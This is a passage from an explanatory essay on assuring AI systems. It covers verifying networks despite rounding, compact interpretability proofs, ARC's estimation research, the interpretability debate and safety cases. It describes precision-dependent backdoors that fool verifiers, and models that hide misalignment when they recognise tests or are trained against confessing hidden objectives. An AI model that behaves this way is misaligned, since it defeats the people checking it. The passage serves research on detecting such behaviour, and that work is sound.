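Rounding also complicated the competition's judging. In earlier years the judges accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could produce a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the judges ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the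 judges did not count the result against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference program rounds too.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid sums like the ones above inside a network that reads handwritten digits and used them as switches for a backdoor. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when images arrived one at a time and 98.11% accurate when they arrived in batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

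Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of operations. The hardest one did not activate in any environment the researchers tried, but a verifier that is claimed to cover the deployed program should still have found it. Planting such a backdoor requires a dishonest developer. If the developer is honest, rounding is mainly a danger when an output is very close to the boundary between two decisions. Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier for deployed networks will have to make strong assumptions about the hardware and software, such as a fixed order of operations.

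Small networks with simple weights can avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, had a language model write the weights of 15 networks from plain-language specifications, without any training. They proved that if the numbers added in each unit are multiples of a common step, and their absolute values total at most 2²⁴ steps, then 32-bit arithmetic adds them exactly in any order. Using this and related arguments, they certified 12 of the networks on every input in a stated range. One of the 12 first had to be corrected because every day of the week it gave was off by one. Another checks 16-digit card numbers, and its proof covers all 10¹⁶ of them by tracking 145 intermediate states.

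The certificates also show where a network stops working. One network that finds shortest paths is correct up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong beyond it, and it failed at exactly the predicted points. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the proofs take little computation because the weights are small integers or short binary fractions, which training does not normally produce. Each task also had an exact specification.

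### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

Verifiers of this kind generally use a network's weights and architecture but no explanation of how it solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 0.9992. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can run a model on all of them and compare the results with the proofs.

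The researchers first worked out how the models do the task. A model gives each number an attention score that rises steadily with its size, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. The model then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the four numbers and a path that bypasses the attention step make almost no difference.

Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the result never exceeds the model's true accuracy, for any model of this type. A proof's length is roughly the number of operations in the calculation. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, which fall into three groups.

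- The brute-force proof runs the model on every input and requires no understanding.
- The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. The attention step computes a weighted average, so if the largest number wins against each of the others separately, it also wins against any mixture of them. The number of cases grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴.
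- The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention rises with size. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst member of the group every time.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Proofs that leave less unexplained tend to be shorter.

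The cubic proof is a very good trade-off. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proof reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The models' actual accuracy doesn't change, but a bank that had only the shortest proof could not rule out errors in 30% of cases.

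These proofs establish average-case claims, since accuracy is an average over all inputs. Unlike an estimate from random tests, they have no sampling error, but a proved accuracy of 0.953 does not show which inputs the network gets wrong.

### Why small errors make a bound useless

A description of a trained network is never exact. In these models, the main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and the rest looks like noise. The noise does little harm in practice because its parts mostly cancel out. Unless we can prove that they cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst way they might combine.

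Suppose a model's correct answer leads by 1, and 1,000 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.3 and the answer will stand. In the worst case, all the terms count against the correct answer, their total is 10 and the answer changes. A proof that must allow for this case fails, even though the model is almost never wrong.

Depth makes this worse. If each layer can triple the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers is about 295. Gross and colleagues ran into the problem within a single layer, where the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. When they replaced each matrix with a simple approximation and assumed the worst case for whatever each approximation left out, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.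 They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out in full, but the shorter proof was supposed to save that work.

The "mean+diff trick" recovers part of the loss. Suppose a proof needs the lowest value of a sum whose two parts both depend on the same number. Minimising each part separately can give that number a different value in each part, which is the same error that occurs with interval bounds in the ReLU example. The trick moves the number's average effect into one part, so that the other depends on it less. This raises the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof guarantees from 0.349 to 0.702.

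Another approach is to change the network. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes projects that try to suppress the noise through further training until it is small enough for a proof to work. Gross and colleagues also suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which would not be proofs.

### Later attempts to turn explanations into proofs

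The models in the 2024 study had no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers of ReLU-like units that do much of a language model's computation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that has one and that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found that each unit in the MLP contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so together the units approximate an integral. They used standard mathematical limits on the error of such an approximation to get a meaningful bound on the layer's output without running it on every input.

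*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare explanations. Two earlier teams had published conflicting accounts of how small networks learn to combine reorderings of a set of objects. Neither account led to a useful bound on accuracy. The paper's own explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models. For the other models, the explanation may be wrong or the bound may be loose.

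Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite the same dispute as a reason why interpretability needs clear criteria for choosing between explanations, and they consider compact proofs a promising criterion. Judging explanations may turn out to be a more practical use of the method than proving bounds. An explanation that yields a short proof of a tight bound has passed a demanding test of faithfulness, even if nobody needs the bound.

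People had to devise all these proofs by hand for one type of model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method for turning any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with a single set of features. The method was tested on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds were meaningful within a single MLP layer but useless for the full model. Part of the error arises because several features act on the same unit, and penalising this during the crosscoder's training helped. When only the strongest feature was kept at each unit, the reconstruction of one layer retained 63% of its performance with the penalty and 10% without it.

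Verifiers can also check the readable substitutes that researchers use to interpret language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) showed that these substitutes can be fragile. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer, the overlap (shared features as a proportion of the features in either list) was between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the substitute. They then used a verifier to calculate an upper bound on how much a substitute could differ from the real layer for any input in a region around a given one. Training a substitute for a layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to keep this bound low reduced it by about 90%.

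Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to stay active. The substitute may not be the cause, since replacing one word changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21% of the time. The proofs also start from a region drawn separately at each layer, because verifiers cannot yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model.

### What "harmless" would have to mean

Even if a verifier could handle the network behind the assistant, someone would still have to give it a set of inputs and a condition that a computer can evaluate. The bank has both for loans, but nobody has them for the claim that the assistant is harmless.

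The inputs are the easier half. The number of possible inputs, perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for prompts of 1,000 tokens, does not by itself prevent a proof. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' certificates covers all 9⁸¹ ways of filling in a Sudoku grid. It is harder to define a set of prompts by meaning, such as all the ways of asking for help with a poison.

The safeNLP benchmark shows one way of trying. It takes a sentence and generates variants with the same meaning, some by altering characters or words and some by having a language model rewrite the sentence. It then converts each variant into 30 numbers and finds the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. But the box may leave out a paraphrase that nobody generated, and it may contain points that match no sentence or match one with a different meaning.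 Because the proof covers only the box, people have to judge how well the box represents the meaning.

A language model normally gives every possible token a probability above zero, so any text is a possible answer to any prompt unless other software cuts off unlikely tokens. The claim that the assistant never produces harmful text is therefore false of every such model. A usable condition on the output would instead limit the probability of a harmful answer, for example to below one in a billion for every prompt.

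The specification would also have to define a harmful answer. A list of forbidden phrases is precise but easy to evade by rewording. A second neural network could classify the answers, but a proof would then establish only that this network labels them harmless. Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on the reader. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a drug, but the same answer may harm someone in crisis. The specification must also require the model to be useful, because otherwise a model that refuses every request would satisfy it.

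*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) addresses this difficulty with a three-part framework. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

This approach avoids some weaknesses of testing and auditing. A proof covers attacks nobody has thought of and failures too rare to sample. Evaluation awareness doesn't matter, because the proof is about the function the network computes rather than its behaviour on one occasion. The regulator also doesn't have to trust the developer's search for faults, because checking a finished proof is usually much easier than finding one. These advantages matter most where a single failure would be catastrophic.

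The main objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. In the aircraft and control benchmarks, a few numbers such as position and speed describe the situation, and equations predict what happens next. Nobody has equations for what a person will do after reading an answer. Supporters can reply that a world model could allow for many possible reactions, but if it allows for every possible reaction, almost no answer will count as safe.

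A second objection is that verifiers are far from handling networks of this size. A third, from Szász and colleagues, is that a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the program that runs. Developers can sometimes avoid both problems by verifying what the AI produces instead of the AI itself. If a model writes a program to sort a list, the specification is exact, because the output must contain the same items in sorted order. An ordinary proof checker can confirm that the program meets this specification, regardless of how the model produced it. This works only for tasks whose results someone can specify, so faster verifiers would not extend it to open-ended conversation.

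Engineers can also prove some properties of the assistant by restricting the software around it. One worst-case claim was that no message under 200 words makes the assistant disclose another customer's data. Suppose conventional software fetches only the logged-in customer's records, and no customer's records were in the training data. If the engineers prove that the software works as intended, the assistant has no other customer's records to disclose, whatever its weights are and however long the message is. But no restriction on access to records would prevent the assistant from giving dangerous medical advice.

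## Would full knowledge of the mechanism be enough?

Developers already have a complete description of every network they train, because the weights determine everything it computes. But nobody can read billions of numbers and work out what an assistant will say about a drug dose. Some simpler models can be read from start to finish, so they are useful for testing how much assurance complete knowledge would give.

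### Models that people can read

The best-known case for readable models is Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Rudin argued that an explanation of a complex model can't be right everywhere, because an explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%, and its users don't know which ones. Rudin recommends using a model that needs no separate explanation.

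Readable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones, contrary to the usual objection. One of Rudin's counterexamples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial scoring product with a secret formula.

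Rudin argues that many different models usually fit a table of data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. This argument is persuasive for data like the bank's, where each column means something by itself. It is much less persuasive for text, and nobody has built a readable model that can do the assistant's job.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case in which researchers found a problem by reading a model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with asthma died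 less often than other patients because hospitals knew the danger and sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that they could not see.

Caruana and colleagues then built a readable model that was about as accurate as the best complex ones they tried. If *p* is the probability of death, the model has the form

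ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where β₀ is a constant, each *f*ᵢ is a curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. Doctors can look at every curve. The asthma effect was there, and someone could correct it by editing that one term.

Reading a model's terms has an advantage over saliency maps, which helped the engineers in Adebayo and colleagues' study mainly if they already suspected the hospital tag. Every term in the pneumonia model is visible, so a doctor who reads them all will find the asthma term without having suspected it.

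### What reading the model leaves open

The doctors recognised the rule as dangerous because they knew how hospitals treat asthma, and the model did not include that information. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, while 5% of those with asthma die after intensive care and 20% would die at home. The model's figure of 5% is then correct for the hospital's records and for new patients who receive the same care, so a validation study would confirm it. It becomes dangerous only when the hospital uses it to decide who can go home, because that changes the care the prediction depends on.

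The loan-scoring model raises similar problems. Suppose it is a readable formula that approves everyone who earns £20,000 or more, except people aged 61. Anyone who reads it will find the exception, which refutes the bank's worst-case claim without any testing. But the bank cannot work out from the formula how many applicants are 61 and earn enough, so it cannot know whether the model wrongly refuses one applicant in 100 or one in a million. It also cannot work out the approval rates of groups A and B, which depend on who applies. And the exception is an error only because the bank's policy is to approve these people.

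A reader who knows *f* completely still needs the input distribution *D* to make any average-case claim, and a specification to make any claim about failure. A model's size also limits how much of it a reader can grasp. Every branch of a decision tree is a readable rule, but nobody can keep 50,000 such rules in mind.

### What a complete account of a large network could mean

People who hope for a complete account of a neural network have at least three different things in mind.

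| Account | Contents | User |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of features | Every concept the network represents, with a label | Someone looking for worrying concepts |
| Readable algorithm | The steps by which the network produces its behaviour | Someone reasoning about inputs nobody has tested |
| Formal explanation | A mathematical description of the network's structure, possibly as large as the network | An algorithm that estimates behaviour |

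The catalogue is the furthest advanced, at least in the number of entries. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), reports that Anthropic, the company he runs, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The 30 million figure may also be too high. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes this work, reports that about 65% of the features in its largest set never became active on a sample of ten million tokens.

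Even a full catalogue would be more like a parts list than an account of how the parts work together. Barez and colleagues point out that a network's activity can contain information that its later layers never use. A feature for "deception" might be active because the model is deceiving someone, or because the user has asked about a spy novel.

A readable algorithm would avoid this problem because it includes the connections. Gao defends this goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and reports progress towards it. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and left out the MLP layers. Gao's team at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team gets these small circuits by training new models to have few connections,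 and has not yet applied the method to a model already in use.

One reader replied to Gao that people probably cannot fully understand a capable model, because it absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Looking up only the details relevant to one question does not solve this, since the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The reader also mentioned self-repair as a practical obstacle. When researchers disable one component, others sometimes compensate, which makes the disabled component look less important than it is.

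### Explanations for an algorithm to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, requires only that an explanation help a computer estimate what the model will do, even if no human can understand it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a "catastrophe detector" *C*, which returns 1 if an output of a model *M* is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The probability of catastrophe is the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) over the distribution of inputs *x*.

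Suppose, in ARC's example, that an analysis of *C* finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions are all true. Suppose also that an analysis of *M* finds that the conditions are independent, and that each is true once in a million inputs. Then

P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding one catastrophe by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating how often each of the three conditions occurs would take about a million runs per condition, or three million in total. Those estimates would be rough, because each condition would occur only about once in its million runs, but even a hundred times as many runs would be far fewer than 10¹⁸.

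The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If one strange kind of message satisfies all three and arrives once in a billion conversations, the true probability is a billion times higher than the estimate, and three million runs would probably not include such a message. Butler and Finelli had the same difficulty with redundant aircraft software. In ARC's plan, the evidence for independence has to come from the model's structure, because samples cannot provide it.

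ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation always exists, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Let *M*_θ be a network with weights θ. Its input has two parts, a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and the task is to estimate the average output over random *x* for a given *c*. The principle states that every network architecture has an estimator *G* that meets the following condition. For any weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every error tolerance ε > 0:

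1. *G* takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. E_c[ ( *G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)] )² ] ≤ ε² E_c[ Var_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)] ].
3. *G* is mechanistic.

E_c and E_x are averages over random *c* and *x*, and Var_x is the variance of the output as *x* varies. The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² samples. With ε = 0.01, *G* gets about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network and has to be at least as accurate as the average of 10,000 samples. Without the context *c*, π could simply contain the right answer, but π isn't long enough to contain the answer for every possible context.

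"Mechanistic" means roughly that *G* deduces its estimate from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose π suggests that the average output is 0 and contains nothing else of use. *G* then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. *G* has to answer 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0, because π gives no structural reason to expect the same output from the other inputs.

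If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its behaviour on tested inputs is a bad guide to its behaviour on other inputs. If the output is always 1, ARC expects that fact to have a short explanation, and *G* may answer 1 once it has that explanation.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, in which another algorithm follows the network's training as it happens and builds π in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the computation needed for training. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, suggests that the principle might give mechanistic interpretability a formal definition tied to practical value.

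### Progress on random networks

Some averages are easy to calculate without sampling. If the input to a single ReLU unit follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to multilayer networks with random weights. Its method never runs the network on an input.

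1. Begin with the distribution of the inputs, here a bell curve.
2. Work out statistics called cumulants for the first layer's activity. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve.
3. Use these to work out the cumulants of the next layer, keep those up to a chosen order *K*, and continue to the last layer.
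4. Return the means at the output.

For networks of fixed depth and width *n*, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of the method reaches a given accuracy about *n* times faster than sampling if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU, but experiments with ReLU were consistent with the result. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

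It did even better on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Running the network 5,695 times would have a 99% chance of producing no such event.

These are the first networks for which ARC has a result this strong, and they are the easiest case. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. It also often takes longer than sampling on real hardware, because nobody has optimised the software. More importantly, the networks were untrained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important,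 and the present method would drop them.

### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of very small trained networks, offered as a challenge to anyone who wants to understand a network fully. One family reads a sequence of numbers and has to give the position of the second largest. The smallest member has ten weights and reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it has to give the position of the smaller one. ARC wrote a perfect version of this network by hand.

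1. After the first number, the two units contain ReLU(*x*₀) and ReLU(−*x*₀).
2. After the second, they contain ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁).
3. The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which is *x*₁ − *x*₀. The score for the second position is the reverse. The smaller number always gets the higher score.

The trained version does almost the same thing, but in some cases it multiplies the two numbers by coefficients that differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC calculated from this difference that the network should make a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to get as good an estimate.

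ARC also tests for full understanding with surprise accounting, which adds up the bits of coincidence that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. For this network the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for the two pairs of coefficients that are almost equal. An explanation gives full understanding if its total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly low enough.

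The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next one it studied in depth has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers found the approximate roles of five of its 16 units. One, for example, holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one. They used the same idea to design a network with 22 units that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have many connections and no known role, and the researchers could not turn what they knew into an estimate of its accuracy that was competitive with sampling.

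Llama-3.1-8B has about 250 million times as many weights as the 32-weight network. This comparison slightly understates other researchers' progress, since Gross and colleagues used compact proofs to get useful accuracy bounds for networks larger than the 32-weight one, without claiming to understand everything in them. Still, partial knowledge of a mechanism can be correct and useful for design but not enough to predict how often the model fails.

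### What ARC says is missing

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers gives a personal and unusually frank list of the gaps in this plan.

- Nobody has a clear definition of "mechanistic".
- ARC does not know how to identify the structure that training adds to a network and turn it into an explanation. It does not fully understand even one non-trivial example, and the researcher calls continued failure here "a huge red flag".
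- The methods assume a known input distribution, but nobody has a formula for what people ask a chatbot.
- The plan requires a mathematical function that scores how good an output is. ARC has spent very little time on this recently.
- ARC would like to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state this idea precisely.

The third gap may be the easiest to close. ARC's researcher suggests learning about the inputs by ordinary sampling, since training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers but has not shaped the inputs that way. The second gap matters for auditors. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were like that, analyzing the finished weights would not help, which is why ARC wants to observe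 the training. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model could not do this.

The pneumonia model lacked an input distribution and a scoring function, so the doctors had to add both. Even a complete explanation of a network would therefore need both from outside.

### Measuring how complete an account is

Researchers who study real language models need a way to measure partial understanding. Barez and colleagues propose measuring it along five dimensions and recommend reporting all five, because researchers now tend to publish the measures on which their methods do well.

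| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of changing each component? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Loss recovery |
| Stability | Do the findings survive a new random seed, other settings or a rewording? | Agreement between repeated runs |
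| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance without them, and with nothing else |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Accuracy of people's predictions with and without it |

Loss recovery applies to methods such as sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a set of features. Researchers measure the model's prediction error, or loss, in its normal state, with the layer's activity removed, and with the rebuilt activity in its place. Then

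loss recovery = (*L*_removed − *L*_rebuilt) / (*L*_removed − *L*_normal).

If the three losses are 10.0 with the activity removed, 2.4 with it rebuilt and 2.0 normally, the recovery is 7.6/8.0, or 95%. Despite this high score, a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 can be the difference between a strong language model and a much weaker one. The score is high mainly because the model performs so badly with a whole layer's activity removed.

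OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured how much such an error worsens a model's predictions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity. When they replaced the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's version, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Another measure is the share of the variation in a layer's activity that the features fail to reproduce, which was up to 35% for Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Templeton and colleagues. Newer designs have smaller errors, but the attribution graphs published in 2025 still needed error terms to match the original model.

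Nobody knows whether the missing part is mostly noise. These measures can't settle the question because they are averages, and rare faults barely change an average. An account that covers 99.9% of a model's behaviour could leave out a thousand backdoors, each triggered by one prompt in a million. Barez and colleagues also warn that components outside an identified circuit may handle edge cases, where help with assurance is most needed.

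Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of an explanation. If the explanation implies that two inputs are equivalent for some part of the network, researchers replace that part's activity on one input with its activity on the other and check whether the model still performs as well. According to Gao, every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so the field has to make progress on weaker ones.

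### Different mechanisms that fit the same evidence

An account can also pass every available test and still not be the only one that does. Consider a network that receives two bits, *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 if they differ. Two formulas describe it equally well:

|*a* − *b*|, and *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

They agree on all four possible inputs. But if *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.5.

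In a real network, researchers can also examine the internal activity, which rules out many candidates but not all. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched small networks trained on logical tasks of this kind. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network's internal activity. These networks were tiny, and researchers may find more or less ambiguity in large ones.

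Catalogues of features have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features, even when everything but their random starting point was the same. Two auditors with equally good tools could therefore search for "deception" in quite different lists of features.

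How much it matters which account is right depends on the claim. If two accounts give the same outputs for every input in *S*, they support the same worst-case claims about *S*, whichever is right. But they can differ about inputs outside *S* and about how the model will change after an update. Developers often want an explanation because they can't test those cases.

### Where Amodei, Gao and Nanda disagree

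Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, which would be highly likely to find problems such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. The strongest reason for wanting one is that a deceptive model would make its outward behaviour misleading. The scan would not have to give a complete account of the model, just as a medical MRI does not explain every cell. Amodei bet in 2025 that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

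The right measure of such a scan is its detection rate, and the results from 2026 fall well short of the goal. In AuditBench, for example, tools that read a model's internals did not help with the models trained more strongly against confessing. But most of the five to ten years remains, and Amodei worried more that very powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

Gao wants full understanding because partial methods leave developers guessing. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values at a time, but a debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding should also stay useful longer, because a developer who knows why a safety method works has some warning of when it will stop working on a different kind of model.

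Another reader of the essay added that training a model against a warning signal may only teach it to hide the signal, whereas developers who understand the cause can fix it. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that the potential benefit justifies pursuing it and that current measures, though imperfect, are good enough to guide research.

The interpretability team that Nanda runs at Google DeepMind spent years on this kind of research and then moved away from it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's account of the change, calls on others to do the same. Nanda (2025) gives two main reasons for the move in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

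The first reason comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to show no misalignment because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers solved this problem with a very simple method. They took the difference between the model's internal activity on a prompt about a test and on a prompt about a real user, and subtracted it. The ambitious attempts at reverse-engineering contributed nothing. The second reason comes from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. These were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but much simpler tools were better at detecting a concept that researchers could already name. Nanda now wants researchers to check their ideas early, usually within two weeks, on a measurable task related to a safety goal.

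Earlier in 2025, Nanda also argued that without a major breakthrough, neither internal nor external methods are likely to give high reliability for AI far more capable than people. A model can fake its behaviour in tests, but interpretability has equally deep problems. The tools miss things, researchers have no list of correct answers to check the results against, and showing that a model contains no deceptive mechanism is far harder than finding one.

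Nanda therefore recommends combining many imperfect methods. Two methods that each detect 90% of hidden objectives would together detect 99% if their failures were independent, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same ones.

Amodei, Gao and Nanda disagree less than the debate suggests. Amodei wants scans used alongside other methods, Gao sees a place for less ambitious research, and Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth funding. They disagree mainly about the part of a model that remains unexplained. Nanda suspects that networks combine some clean, understandable structure with a long tail of messy special cases, and guesses that abilities such as deception belong to the clean part. If that is right, a scan like Amodei's could work long before anyone understands the whole model, but Nanda would not rely on this guess for a very powerful system. Gao wants to keep shrinking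 the unexplained part under increasingly strict tests, while ARC wants an algorithm to estimate how much harm that part could do.

They also disagree about how to use the time available. Gao's programme begins with small models and might next produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. If very powerful AI is a year or two away, this programme is probably too slow, and methods that already work on today's models are worth more. If it is ten years away, or if AI systems can do much of the research themselves, the ambitious programme has a better chance. Nanda declines to predict what large numbers of such systems could achieve.

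## What would a complete account have to contain?

Nanda's advice to combine many imperfect methods doesn't specify how. Engineers in other industries do it with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Aerospace companies and carmakers now use them too, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

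### A safety case for the assistant

Suppose an online pharmacy wants to offer the assistant to its customers. Its safety case would have five parts.

- The top claim is the conclusion. Here it might be that version 3.2 of the model, with the pharmacy's current filters and record-access software, is safe enough to answer adult customers' questions about medicines until 1 March.
- Sub-claims are narrower statements that support the top claim.
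- The argument explains why the top claim follows from the sub-claims.
- Evidence consists of the findings that support each sub-claim.
- Defeaters are reasons the argument might fail, such as a flawed test or a danger that nobody listed.

An explanation, a test, an audit and a proof could each support a different sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous medical advice | Test: no failures in 30,000 random conversations from a pilot | The pilot's customers asked easier questions than later ones will |
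| The assistant cannot disclose another customer's records | Proof: the access software fetches only the logged-in customer's records | Some customers' records were in the training data |
| The assistant has no hidden objective, such as selling people medicine they don't need | Audit: investigators found nothing, with methods that find half of all planted objectives | Natural objectives may be harder to find than planted ones |
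| The assistant no longer copies wrong doses from leaflets that customers paste in | Explanation: changing the dose in a leaflet changed the answer, so engineers added a check against a medicines database | Something else also causes wrong doses |

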